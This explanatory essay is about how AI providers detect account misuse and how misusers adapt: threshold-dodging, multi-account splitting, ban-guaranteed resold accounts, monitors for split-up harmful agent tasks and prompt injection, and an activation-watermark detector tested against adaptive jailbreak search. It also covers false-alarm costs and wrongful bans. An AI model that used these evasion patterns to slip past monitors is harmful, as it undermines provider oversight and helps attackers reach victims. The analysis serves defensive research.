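Misusers adapt because someone is trying to detect them, whereas concept drift happens whether or not anyone is. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Classification* (2004) that methods for handling drift can't solve the problem of adaptation, because they allow the data to change over time but not in response to the classifier. A provider that retrained its detector every week would still be training it on what misusers did before they last adapted.

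### Adversarial classification as a game

Dalvi and colleagues treat detection as a game between a classifier and an adversary who can alter the classifier's input but loses points for doing so. They tested the idea on spam. In the simplest version, the spammer gains 20 points for each spam email that gets past the filter and loses 1 point for each innocent-looking word added to disguise it. The filter gains 1 point for each email it sorts correctly, and loses 1 for each spam email it lets through and 10 for each legitimate email it blocks.

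The filter is first trained on undisguised email. The spammer then looks for the smallest disguise that will work. Suppose the filter blocks any email that scores above zero, and each added word lowers the score by 0.5. The spammer gains 20 points if a spam email gets through but loses 1 point for each added word. A spam email that scores 3 needs six extra words, so the spammer loses 6 points to gain 20. An email that scores 12 would need 24 words, and the 24 points lost would exceed the 20 gained, so the spammer sends it unchanged and the filter blocks it.

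The filter then anticipates the disguise by recalculating how likely spam is to look like a given email, x′:

P′(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam)

The sum covers every original email x that the spammer would send in the form x′. Suppose 20 legitimate emails and two ordinary spam emails contain a certain combination of words. Under these payoffs, the filter should block emails with that combination only if spam outnumbers legitimate email by more than 5.5 to 1, so it should let them through. But if spammers would disguise another 200 emails using the same combination, the ratio rises to about 10 to 1, and the filter should block them all.

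Dalvi and colleagues tried this on messages from a linguistics mailing list, of which 481 were spam and 2,412 were legitimate.

| Filter | Spammer's disguise | Spam missed | Legitimate emails blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary | Added words | 481 | 2 |
| Anticipates the spammer | Added words | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary | Synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Anticipates the spammer | Synonyms | 164 | 1 |

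The ordinary filter became useless once spammers could add words, while the filter designed for this tactic worked as well as if the spam had not been disguised. It also blocked fewer legitimate emails, because it was built on the assumption that every spammer who can disguise an email will do so, and it therefore treats a suspicious email with no disguise as legitimate. This means that a spammer who doesn't know about the filter, and so doesn't disguise their emails, could get through.

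Not all real misusers are so well informed. Bolton and Hand point out that new criminals keep arriving who don't know which methods have been detected before, so earlier detectors need to keep running alongside the latest ones. Even experienced groups can be conspicuous. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the North Korean group APT45 sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse software vulnerabilities.

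When Dalvi and colleagues let the game run for many rounds, it never settled. Words that spammers added as camouflage became signs of spam, so spammers dropped them. The words then stopped being signs of spam, and spammers used them again. A provider that retires a rule because nobody triggers it any more may see the old behaviour return.

The results also depend on the spammer knowing the filter's probabilities and the filter's designer knowing what every disguise costs the spammer. Dalvi and colleagues concede that this is unlikely in practice, though they think each side could make a rough guess. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, call the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and instead study how an attacker could learn about a classifier. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), a review, found that later refinements of the 2004 model still assumed that both sides know each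 other's parameters.

Even partial knowledge of how misusers behave can help a detector. *Adversarial classification* (2018) tested a spam filter that works with uncertain estimates of the spammer's behaviour. With better estimates, the filter missed less spam and blocked fewer legitimate emails. A model provider knows little about what a disguise costs a misuser, although relay prices offer some clues.

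### Four responses to a detector

A misuser who cuts back from 60 code requests a day to ten to stay below a threshold gives up five-sixths of the free work. Even ten extra requests a day add up, and the CUSUM test in the earlier example detected them within five days. Staying just below a limit can itself be suspicious, since 300 accounts are unlikely to all stop at between 950 and 999 requests a day by coincidence. But if the provider publishes a limit of 1,000, honest developers will also program their applications to stop there. A patient misuser could increase use slowly enough to shift the account's profile, which is one reason to update profiles cautiously.

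Imitating normal use can take a lot of effort or almost none, depending on the application. Code looks different from cooking questions, so someone using the recipe application as a programming assistant would have to hide the code requests among cooking questions. This takes extra time and tokens and does not reduce the number of code requests. In security work, a false explanation may be enough. Google Threat Intelligence Group observed a group it calls UNC2814 telling Gemini to act as a senior security auditor, and an honest auditor might begin the same way. The provider still has the model's answers, which have to contain whatever the misuser wanted. A proxy network that mixes in unrelated customers' requests makes those answers harder to find but does not remove them.

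Spreading work over many accounts keeps the activity on each one small, but the misuser has to obtain the accounts, pay for them and combine the results. If the work is a single long task, the model on each account also lacks context from the others. The accounts may still share payment cards, addresses, timing or text, which could link them. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that misusers now rely on automated registration and move from account to account, partly to exploit free trials. This probably makes each new account cheaper, but automation can also make the accounts look alike.

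Finally, a misuser can switch to another commercial provider or to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. ReliaQuest, a security company, describes criminals moving to open-weight models with fewer safeguards, though a misuser who does this may have to accept a weaker model and pay for hardware. The original provider sees only that the account has stopped sending requests, which also happens when an honest start-up fails. A second commercial provider would see a new account with no history, and could recognise the misuser only if the first had shared what it knew. If the misuser runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no provider sees the requests, so any evidence has to come from the victims or from the misuser's equipment.

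A misuser can also move to another model from the same company. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers notable cases from December 2025 to August 2026, and only one, a distillation case, involved its most capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos. Anthropic says safeguards make these models much less useful for cyberattacks. That plausibly explains why they rarely appear in the cases, but attackers may also have found the older models good enough, or used the newer ones without Anthropic noticing.

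### Accounts with a guarantee

Detection normally deters a misuser partly because a ban prevents any later use of the account. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) models the attacker's payoff as the reward from an attack minus a penalty if the defender detects it. One can interpret that penalty as the value of the future attacks the attacker has lost.

Google's John Hultquist told the Financial Times that AI companies' monitoring had led some sellers of AI accounts to offer "guaranteed access". According to 凤凰网's report on the interview, these sellers supply new login details for free if the provider bans the first account. A buyer whose seller reliably does this loses only a little time to a ban, but the report doesn't say how many sellers offer the guarantee or how often they honor it.

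The seller still has to find another account. The same article reports discounts of up to 97% and lists the top ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions at $200 a month, so the cheapest equivalent would cost a customer about $6 a month. The table shows what one customer would cost the seller in a 30-day month if each account cost the seller $3, which is an invented figure.

| Average time before a ban | Accounts needed per month | Cost to the seller |
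|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1 | $3 |
| 15 days | 2 | $6 |
| 5 days | 6 | $18 |
| 11 hours | About 65 | About $196 |

If the provider banned each account after five days, the seller would lose money at the old price but could charge $20 and still undercut the provider by 90%. The provider would have to find each account within about 11 hours to remove the discount through bans alone. If each account cost the seller $30, four or five days would be fast enough. Making accounts harder to obtain can therefore matter as much as detecting them quickly.

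One attacker in Anthropic's report used a stolen API key against other organisations for roughly three weeks. A delay of that length would be much too long in either case. The key came from a victim's software supplier, so it may have cost the attacker very little.

Guarantees also make the number of bans a poor measure of progress. If 500 customers each have six accounts banned and replaced in a month, the provider can report 3,000 bans even though all 500 still have access.

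### Harmful tasks in small pieces

Misusers can also split a harmful task into requests that look harmless one at a time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026) tests how well monitors recognise this. The University of Oxford benchmark contains about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work and compares 17 monitor configurations. Some transcripts contain split-up tasks, usually of about seven requests. Others contain prompt injection, in which text from a tool or web page gives the agent a harmful instruction.

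The researchers measured overall performance by AUC, the area under the curve that plots misuse caught against false alarms as the threshold changes. It equals the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor would have an AUC of 1.

The researchers also checked when each monitor first raised an alarm. In one transcript, the agent drafts what looks like an ordinary notice from a company's IT department. Eleven messages later, it starts sending the notice to employees to collect their passwords, and near the end it emails the stolen data to the attacker. The researchers counted an alarm as well timed if it came after the agent's first harmful commitment but before the agent completed the overall goal.

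These results are for split-up tasks, with Google's Gemma 4 as the monitor. In the last two columns, the monitors could flag at most 10% of benign transcripts.

| What the monitor judges | AUC | Harmful transcripts flagged | First alarm well timed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, read alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| The overall intent of the conversation | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's latest action, in context | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
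| Passages selected by another model | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

Judging overall intent worked best for split-up tasks but was little better than guessing for prompt injection, with an AUC of 0.52. Pramod and colleagues therefore recommend judging the agent's actions, which worked for both. But their best monitor timed its first alarm well in only half of the split-up tasks. They chose the thresholds that scored best on the test data, and setting them on separate data lowered the timing scores by about 12 percentage points on average.

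Most badly timed alarms came too early, often during preparation. Early alarms matter more to a provider that blocks conversations automatically than to one choosing accounts to investigate, because the person may by then have asked only for a notice from an IT department. With most of the models tested, monitors also flagged 28–48% of conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step and no harm happened.

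These results concern people who split up a task without trying to fool these particular monitors. Pramod and colleagues write that good results on the benchmark are no evidence that a monitor is robust to an intentional adversary. A single model, Gemma 4, wrote all the agents' replies and simulated all the tools, so real transcripts may be more varied.

The researchers also did not test tasks spread over several accounts. Their paper discusses a similar arrangement, in which a coordinating agent gives each piece to a different agent and no single transcript reveals the goal. A monitor that reads each transcript separately is limited in much the same way as the one that read each message alone, which missed 22% of the harmful transcripts. The share missed could be larger with separate accounts. In the benchmark, the agent wrote each message with the whole conversation in view, so one message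 could still hint at the plan, but a model that receives only one piece on a separate account has no access to the plan.

The paper suggests watching the coordinator, because its transcript contains every piece. But the coordinator may be a person with a notebook, or an open-weight model on that person's computer. The provider would then have to link the accounts before a monitor had anything useful to read.

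### A public method with a secret key

Misusers adapt most easily to a detector they can copy and study privately. In *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) try to make the copy less useful. They follow Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key.

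Like the Iris Cyber Probe, their detector reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. The key determines a random direction in the space of these activations, and the provider fine-tunes the model so that its activations move towards this secret direction during a harmful answer and away from it during a harmless one. The detector then measures how closely the activations align with the direction, giving more weight to later parts of the answer. An attacker who knows the method can build a similar model and detector, but has to use a guessed key that differs from the provider's.

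The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, with each detector set to flag 1% of benign answers. They used AutoDAN, a program that keeps rewriting a prompt until the model gives a harmful answer. In the second version of the test, the program also had to evade a copy of the detector or a closely related one.

| Detector | Harmful answers missed, ordinary search | Harmful answers missed, search against a similar detector |
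|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard | 88% | 79% |
| Probe without a key | 75% | 93% |
| Activation watermark | 68% | 37% |

The 37% is a large improvement on the other detectors, but it probably overstates the protection. Practising against the wrong key made the attacks easier to detect than no practice at all. Aremu and colleagues explain that evading one random key does not help against another, but this shows only why the practice didn't help, not why it made things worse for the attacker. An attacker who knew these results would skip it and use the ordinary search, which got past the watermark 68% of the time. The fairest comparison is therefore between 68% and the 88–93% success rates of the best attacks on the other detectors, which is still an improvement but a much smaller one.

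Practising against four keys at once did not help the attacker either. Only 16 of 1,000 candidate prompts passed all four, and six of those also passed a fifth key. On three other kinds of attack, the watermark missed 34–67% of harmful answers. It beat all the other detectors on two of these attacks and lost to the probe on the third, by 46% to 33%.

The watermark made the model slightly worse at some tasks, lowering its score on a programming test by 2.2 percentage points. If a key leaked, the provider would have to fine-tune the model again to replace it, which is much more work than changing a password. Like other harm detectors, the watermark would also miss harmless programming requests sent through a recipe application.

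The test also assumed that attackers never learn whether the real detector flagged them. In practice, they can learn this from a ban. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents tested its malware against security products and rebuilt it until they no longer detected it. The group could keep testing because it could see the result. A misuser of a model risks an account on each test, but loses little if the account comes with a replacement guarantee. A provider could delay its bans, or ban accounts in batches, so that misusers can't tell which request gave them away. Misuse would continue until the ban, which may be tolerable for stolen homework help but not for an attack on a hospital.

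### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Banks and telephone companies have mostly kept their detectors secret because a detailed public description would give criminals the information they need to evade them. Bolton and Hand accept this reason, but they also note that companies withhold their data and often censor their results, which makes the methods hard to assess. A company can then believe or advertise that its detector works without outsiders being able to check.

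Secrecy about model traffic has the same drawback. If a provider suspends an honest developer's account, the developer cannot tell whether the detector is usually right. Aremu and colleagues raise a related concern that hidden monitoring with their own method could enforce rules that users might dispute if they knew about them.

Much of this secrecy seems unnecessary. A recipe thief gains a lot from knowing that an alert triggers at 50 extra code requests a day, but very little from knowing that 30% of last year's suspensions were mistakes. A provider could publish its rules, the kinds of data it examines and its error rates, while keeping its thresholds and keys secret. It could also let outside researchers test the detector under a confidentiality agreement. Some risk would remain, because criminals could use a published rate of missed misuse to find where detection is weakest. A confidential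 audit of that rate seems more sensible than publishing it.

Too much secrecy between providers can also help misusers. If knowledge of the adversary reduces both false positives and false negatives, as the 2018 spam experiments suggest, providers that share nothing with one another lose some of that benefit. A misuser banned by one provider can try the same approach at another.

### When higher costs are a success

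Bolton and Hand write that a company can reduce fraud as far as it likes, but only with corresponding effort and cost. Eliminating misuse is therefore unrealistic, but a provider can aim to make it unprofitable. The effort and cost required depend on what the misuser wants.

Once a relay costs as much as official access, its customers have little reason to use it unless they cannot buy directly, and some will start buying from the provider. Underground prices are therefore a rough but useful measure of how well detection is working. Techzine reports that one marketplace, silver.inc, sold stolen access at 40–60% below the official price, a much smaller discount than the 97% reported by the Financial Times. If detection is improving, discounts should shrink over time for the same model and quality of service. A provider would have to make test purchases to check this, because a relay that secretly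 substitutes a cheaper model can keep its prices low.

A spy or an extortionist may value access at far more than $200 a month, so higher costs might not stop them, though they might slow them down or limit how many targets they can attack. Providers also have to spend money and time on detection. Anthropic writes that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders", because attackers can automatically rebuild malware faster than security companies can write new rules to detect it. That claim is about antivirus products, not the monitoring of model accounts, but a provider could face the same problem if a misuser could create each new account in seconds and an analyst needed an hour to investigate it.

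A provider that wants to stop paying for stolen computation succeeds when misusers move elsewhere, but the target of a phishing email benefits only if the replacement model is less capable, more expensive or slower to set up. A criminal who needs short, convincing emails may lose almost nothing by switching to an open-weight model, though the switch may greatly hinder one who needs help with a difficult intrusion. Detection is therefore likely to prevent more harm where the misuser depends on abilities that only the best commercial models have.

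## False alarms and what they cost

Bolton and Hand use an example to show how a low base rate lowers precision. A detector correctly identifies 99% of legitimate records and 99% of fraudulent ones, and 1 record in 1,000 is fraudulent. Among 100,000 records, it would catch 99 of the 100 frauds. It would also flag 1% of the 99,900 legitimate records, or 999. Only about 9 in every 100 flagged records would be fraudulent, and an investigator would have to examine all 100 to find them.

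Examining flagged transactions may cost more than the fraud itself. In another of their illustrations, 0.1% of 100 million transactions are fraudulent, and each fraud costs the company £10. The 99% detector would flag about 1.1 million transactions, and the frauds among them would be worth £990,000. The company would lose money if it spent more than about 90p on each flag. That might pay for an automated text message to the customer, but probably not for a phone call.

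Good prevention makes a detector's flags less reliable because it lowers the base rate. Bolton and Hand mention a database of card payments in which an earlier system had cut the share of fraud from 0.2% to 0.1%. With the 99% detector, about 17% of flags would have been correct before that cut and 9% after it.

### Two million people cut off

Suppose a provider has 100,000 developer accounts, 100 of which are misused. Its detector catches 90% of the misused accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones. That gives 90 correct flags and 999 false ones, so 8.3% of the flagged accounts are actually misused. A 1% false positive rate is not especially high; the Iris Cyber Probe wrongly flagged more than 5% of benign sessions.

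If each application serves 2,000 people and the provider suspends every flagged account, it wrongly cuts off about 2 million people. Many of the people served through the other 90 flagged accounts may be innocent too. For example, if a thief has the furniture shop's key, the provider is right that someone is misusing the account, but suspending it also stops the shop's customers from getting answers about their sofas.

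Catching more of the misuse would barely improve the precision. Reducing false positives would help far more:

| | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| Detector catches all misuse | 100 | 999 | 9.1% |
| False positive rate of 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 1,000 misused accounts instead of 100 | 900 | 990 | 48% |

The last row uses the same detector as the original example. A provider that measured the detector's precision during a wave of key thefts would therefore get a figure much too high for a quiet month.

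### What investigators see

Cahill and colleagues show that the false positive rate can differ widely from the share of suspects who are innocent. If a phone company has 1,000,000 legitimate accounts and wrongly flags 100 of them, its false alarm rate is 0.01%. But if its analysts investigate 20 cases and find fraud in 8, the company may feel that the "real false alarm rate" is 60%. Both figures can be accurate, because the first is a share of all legitimate accounts and the second is a share of the cases that analysts opened.

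Honest customers care most about the 0.01%, the chance that the company flags them. Analysts deal with the 60%, the share of flags that are wrong. Cahill and colleagues note that this is the only error rate a company can easily learn from its own work. The provider in the example could truthfully advertise a false positive rate of 1% even though 92% of its flags were wrong.

A precision of 8.3% is still useful to an investigator, because misuse is 83 times as common among the flagged accounts as among all accounts. But the analysts may not have time to open every flagged account. Suppose they open the 200 with the highest scores and find misuse in 60. They have then found 60% of the misused accounts, although the detector flagged 90%. Cahill and colleagues measure detection separately at each stage for this reason. They also describe a simple rule that drops a case from the queue if, within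 a set number of days, nobody has opened it and the detector has not flagged it again.

False alarms also build up over time. If the detector ran every day and flagged a new random 1% of legitimate accounts each time, it would flag 26% of them at least once in a month and 97% in a year. The real totals would probably be lower, because the detector would flag the same unusual accounts repeatedly. But Cahill and colleagues similarly conclude that a telephone company that wants to find all fraud as soon as it starts has to mislabel many, if not most, legitimate accounts at least once.

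### The cost threshold

Whether a provider should act on a flag depends on p, the probability that the account is misused, and on the costs of two mistakes. C_FP is the cost of acting against an honest account (a false positive), and C_FN is the cost of leaving misuse alone (a false negative). If the provider acts, its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it does nothing, its expected cost is p × C_FN. It should act when doing nothing would cost more:

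p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

Rearranging this gives the threshold:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose a wrongful suspension costs $5,000 and a missed case of misuse costs $20,000. The threshold for suspending an account is then a 20% probability of misuse (5,000/25,000). The flagged accounts in the example average only 8.3%, so the provider should not suspend them all. Suspending them all would prevent $1.8 million of misuse but cause almost $5 million of damage to honest developers.

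Some flagged accounts will have a probability of misuse above 20%, and a little more evidence can identify them. Since the detector flags 90% of misused accounts and 1% of legitimate ones, a flag raises the odds of misuse from 1:999 to about 1:11. A second sign would raise the probability to about 20% if it were about three times as common among misused flagged accounts as among legitimate ones. Requests from a network where the developer has no servers might be such a sign.

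The threshold for a check is much lower. A $50 check is worthwhile when p × $20,000 is more than $50, or p is more than 0.25%. This assumes that the check stops all the misuse; if it stopped only half, the threshold would be 0.5%. Checking all 1,089 flagged accounts would cost about $54,000 and could prevent $1.8 million of misuse, while checking all 100,000 accounts would cost $5 million and prevent at most $2 million. A flag from this detector is therefore easily reliable enough to justify a check, though much too unreliable to justify a suspension.

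The result depends on whose losses the provider counts. If it counted only its own lost revenue from a wrongful suspension, say $500, the threshold would fall to 2.4%, and the provider would suspend every flagged account. Developers and their customers would bear the other $4,500. A provider that ignored phishing victims' losses would make the opposite mistake and act too rarely.

Card issuers also have trouble estimating the cost of wrongly suspecting a customer. Bolton and Hand write that any action implying an innocent customer may be under suspicion is bad for customer relations, but they don't estimate the cost. An issuer can at least see whether the customer keeps using the card, while a model provider that suspends an application can't see how many of the application's end users stopped using the developer's products.

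### Graded responses

Besides suspending an account or doing nothing, a provider can ask the developer a question, limit the account's rate of requests, or have a person review the case. Each response has its own threshold, which depends on its cost and the share of misuse it stops. The costs and shares below are invented, with a missed case again costing $20,000.

| Response | Cost if the account is honest | Share of misuse stopped | Better than nothing above |
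|---|---|---|---|
| Question to the developer | $10 | 10% | 0.5% |
| Rate limit | $200 | 50% | 2% |
| Human review | $50 | 100% | 0.25% |
| Suspension | $5,000 | 100% | 20% |

At a probability of 8.3%, the review is the best choice because it saves about $1,600 per flagged account on average, compared with $640 for the rate limit and $160 for the question. But reviewers are scarce, while software can send a question or set a limit. A provider might send the question to every flagged developer, limit the accounts that remain suspicious, and keep its reviewers for the accounts with the highest scores.

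The best response also depends on the kind of misuse. Asking the developer works well for key theft because the developer also wants to stop the thief, but a developer who has lied about an application can lie again. A rate limit would have contained the theft of 500,000 calls that Google described, but it wouldn't stop someone who needs only one convincing phishing email.

The 20% threshold for suspension assumes the only alternative is to do nothing. If the provider could get an instant and perfectly reliable review for $50, it should suspend an account without one only when p is above 99%, because skipping the review saves $50 but risks a $5,000 false alarm. Real reviews take time, and if half of the $20,000 in damage happened before the review was finished, immediate suspension would be cheaper when p is above 33%.

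Cahill and colleagues treat fraud on telephone accounts in much the same way. A single call may be so blatant that the company will declare fraud at once. When the evidence is ambiguous, or new customers are expensive to attract, the company may want an analyst to investigate before it restricts the account.

OpenAI describes a graded response to suspected misuse in its guide to safety checks for developers. OpenAI may first delay an answer while it runs further checks. If it is highly confident that an end user has broken its policies, it blocks that person's safety identifier, a stable code that the developer can attach to each user's requests. If a developer's organisation repeatedly reaches high risk levels, its requests return an error and OpenAI sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model.

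The seven days give an honest developer time to find the cause. An innocent end user has no such chance because, according to the guide, OpenAI cannot currently unblock an identifier. That user may not even have an OpenAI account from which to complain.

Identifiers mainly help by letting the provider act against one person instead of a whole application. OpenAI tells developers that this reduces the chance that one user's misuse will disrupt everyone's access, and Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* gives the same reason. But identifiers do not reduce false alarms by themselves. The 100,000 applications in the example serve 200 million people, so a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of those people would still block 2 million. If the provider checked only users of the 1,089 flagged applications, the same error rate would affect about 22,000.

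### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the most useful public figures on how often a provider reverses its bans. The table compares them with figures from the page's January 2026 and August 2025 editions and from an earlier version called *Platform Security* (2025).

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals as a share of appeals |
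|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned nearly eight times as many accounts as in the previous six months and reversed about 25 times as many bans. Its detectors may have made more mistakes as it expanded enforcement, or its reviewers may have become more lenient or better at recognising mistakes, but the figures don't show which.

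The appeal figures also leave the error rate very uncertain. The 42,000 reversals amount to 0.37% of the bans, which probably underestimates wrongful bans because most people did not appeal. An error rate of 10.6% across all the bans would mean about 1.2 million wrongful bans. That is probably too high, because innocent people have more reason to appeal and someone who registered thousands of accounts with a script is unlikely to appeal for each one. Even with the true share of wrongful bans, calculating the false positive rate would require the number of legitimate accounts that Anthropic did not ban.

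Anthropic does not separate developers' API accounts from ordinary subscriptions in these totals, so readers cannot tell how many applications it cut off. One reversal could restore a student's chat history or a service with 2,000 users.

OpenAI's published figures for Europe have a similar gap. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the figures cover ChatGPT, its search function, custom GPTs, the video generator Sora and the developer forum, but not the API. They also count some warnings as suspensions, so the suspension total overstates how many people OpenAI cut off.

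### Documented mistakes

In the clearest individual case, the provider admitted its mistake. 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026) reports that on 23 October OpenAI closed a security researcher's account for "cyber abuse". The researcher, known as log4j, had used the service to study the software of a Samsung television at home, and had about $500 of credit in the account. Eleven days later, OpenAI restored access and apologised by email, saying it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account.

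Koebler (2026) reports in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* that others who used AI to take apart their own devices had similar problems. An OpenAI engineer, Tarun Gogineni, wrote that the blocks were "mostly accidental", that the company does not prohibit reverse engineering, and that the boundary is difficult to draw. As with the security tool, honest and dishonest users may send the same requests, so a lower threshold that catches more attackers will also catch more hobbyists.

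In April 2026, Anthropic cut off Belo, a financial technology company. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that staff lost more than 60 accounts they relied on for their daily work. In its email, Anthropic cited an unspecified breach of its usage policy, and Belo could appeal only through a web form. Belo regained access after 15 hours, apparently because the suspension had been a false positive.

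Anthropic's restoration of Belo's accounts does not quite confirm a false positive, although OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026) treats it as confirmation. A provider might also restore a customer to end bad publicity. Belo's chief executive had complained on X and many outlets had covered the story, but Tom's Hardware could not tell whether this had influenced Anthropic.

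Less prominent customers may wait longer. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, an employee of an agricultural technology company, writing as alpinisme, says about 70 colleagues found their accounts suspended on the same Monday. Each suspension email offered an individual appeal, so the employee at first looked for a personal reason for the ban. A day later, the company was still waiting for an answer. This is one person's account, and the post doesn't establish whether the ban was a mistake.

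Errors can also spread from one account to others. 新浪网's *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026) reports that OpenAI closed a wave of accounts on 8 November. The most affected included accounts that were registered in bulk, shared payment cards or devices, or were used for resale. Some customers said they had followed the rules and lost their accounts only because the system linked them to banned ones. OpenAI's support team referred people to the appeal process without explaining the closures.

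A reseller could make the same complaint, so complaints like these do not prove that the accounts were wrongly linked. But they show why one mistaken ban can do a lot of harm. Cahill and colleagues recommend tools that close all of a customer's accounts when an analyst closes one for fraud. If the analyst is wrong about that account, or the system is wrong about which accounts belong together, such a tool can automatically close legitimate accounts.

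Some wrongful suspensions result from faults rather than difficult judgements. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a copy of a notice about OpenAI's service, records that OpenAI restored "incorrectly suspended users" on 5 June after an incident lasting 2 hours and 42 minutes. In the forum thread *Account Deactivated*, OpenAI's support team acknowledged a known issue that had closed some accounts by mistake, while a user complained that OpenAI was refusing appeals without explanation. If some of those appeals were about accounts closed by this issue, a rejected appeal is poor evidence of misuse.

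Google's February 2026 restrictions on subscribers who used outside tools were a different case, because its detectors had largely flagged the right accounts. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that on 27 February Google restored access for every restricted user of Antigravity, its coding product, but kept the ban on outside tools. In *Appeal for API access disabled / Lost access to gemini-cli/Antigravity*, Google's forum staff called this a "system-wide automated unban". Google had apparently decided that the penalty was too severe for people who might not have known the rule, and a count of false positives would not include this kind of error.

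The harm from a wrongful ban depends partly on what the customer can still do. Anthropic lets people with banned Free, Pro or Max accounts log in to export their data. Some people affected by OpenAI's November closures said they could no longer reach their old conversations or work. Letting banned customers export their files reduces the harm from mistakes without weakening the detector. It helps developers less, because their own customers still need answers right away.

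### Developers who pay for their users

A developer can lose access because of requests that someone else wrote. Alvarez (2025), in *unexpected OpenAI API Resource Block*, reports that Microsoft temporarily blocked an application's access to OpenAI's models over possible breaches of its content policy. The developer suspected that medical students had uploaded study material with explicit anatomical or clinical language, in which case the students had done nothing wrong either. The developer argued that the service should have refused only the problematic request. That would have been much less disruptive, at least for a first offence.

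In *Company API account wrongly deactivated over a child-safety flag*, a company writes that OpenAI closed its account over an alleged child-safety violation. The company said it had used the account for three small demonstrations on its website, and it suspected that someone had stolen a key. It appealed and lost. If a thief did use the key, OpenAI may have been right about the requests but wrong about who was responsible. In that case, blocking the key would have stopped the thief without punishing the company. But the company offers no proof of a theft, and a guilty customer would also have reason to claim one.

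Developers can also trigger a false alarm by testing their own software. One developer lost access to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud during a load test, which sends many requests in a short time to see whether an application can handle them. According to a reply in *AzureOpenAI Error*, automated monitoring may block legitimate traffic that resembles abuse, and this had happened to other customers preparing for a launch. Developers could avoid the problem by telling the provider about the test in advance, but only if the provider has a way to receive such notices.

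An explanation would let honest developers correct whatever caused the alarm. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer describes getting a warning during ordinary work on business software. The reply to the developer's appeal did not identify the prompt or the rule. Without that information, a developer cannot tell whether to change the software, replace a stolen key or wait. The provider could name the general rule and the date of the request without revealing its thresholds.

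### Misuse without a price

The fourth premise of the argument for borrowing fraud methods is that the provider can compare the harm from different errors. This holds reasonably well for stolen phone calls and stolen computation, because both have a price. It fails for misuse that has a very small chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a request for help with a biological weapon.

Suppose such a catastrophe would cost $1 billion, and a wrongful suspension still costs $5,000. The threshold then depends almost entirely on how often a missed case would lead to the catastrophe:

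| Missed cases that end in catastrophe | Expected cost of a missed case | Threshold for suspension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $100 million | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100,000 | 4.8% |
| 1 in 10 million | $100 | 98% |

Nobody has enough experience of such attacks to choose between these rows. With the figure in the top row, the provider in the earlier example would have to suspend all its customers, because even an unflagged account would have about a 0.01% chance of being misused. At 1 in 10 million, it would hardly ever suspend anyone. The formula is correct, but the provider cannot use it to decide whom to suspend when one of its inputs is a guess.

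Still, there is a good argument for tolerating more false alarms here. A provider can reverse a wrongful suspension, apologise and refund the customer, but it cannot undo a mass poisoning, and the victims never agreed to bear the risk. When the size of a possible disaster is uncertain, it seems reasonable to give the larger estimates considerable weight.

OpenAI already treats these subjects differently. Its guide specifically lists risky or suspicious activity in biology and chemistry as grounds for blocking an end user, and the company offers a special access programme to customers who need fewer restrictions for beneficial work in the life sciences. Such a programme makes false alarms less disruptive for the people most likely to trigger them. It can also improve precision. If 500 of the 999 false flags in the earlier example came from biologists the provider had already vetted, ignoring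 those flags would raise precision from 8.3% to about 15%.

False alarms do harm that a refund doesn't repair. An honest biologist who loses access may be working on a vaccine, and the value of that work is as hard to estimate as the damage from an attack. Too many false alarms can also make detection worse. If one account in a million belongs to someone planning a catastrophe and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the rest, reviewers will see about 10,000 innocent accounts for each guilty one. Reviewers who have already cleared thousands of biologists may well clear the attacker too.

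Strict enforcement may also drive people to models that no provider monitors. Koebler reports that a few enthusiasts who reverse-engineer their devices say they are moving away from the large companies' models, though their statements don't measure how common this is. If a suspension only moves an attacker elsewhere, the provider has prevented less than the full cost of the attack and should not use the full cost in the formula.

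False alarms are therefore much easier to justify when the response is cheap and reversible than when it suspends a whole application. If holding back one answer until someone has reviewed it costs an honest developer $1, and the review costs the provider $50, then 10,000 false alarms for each real case would cost about $510,000. Many people would consider that a reasonable price for stopping a serious attack. Suspending the same 10,000 developers would cost $50 million and cut off 20 million end users.

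## Identity and privacy

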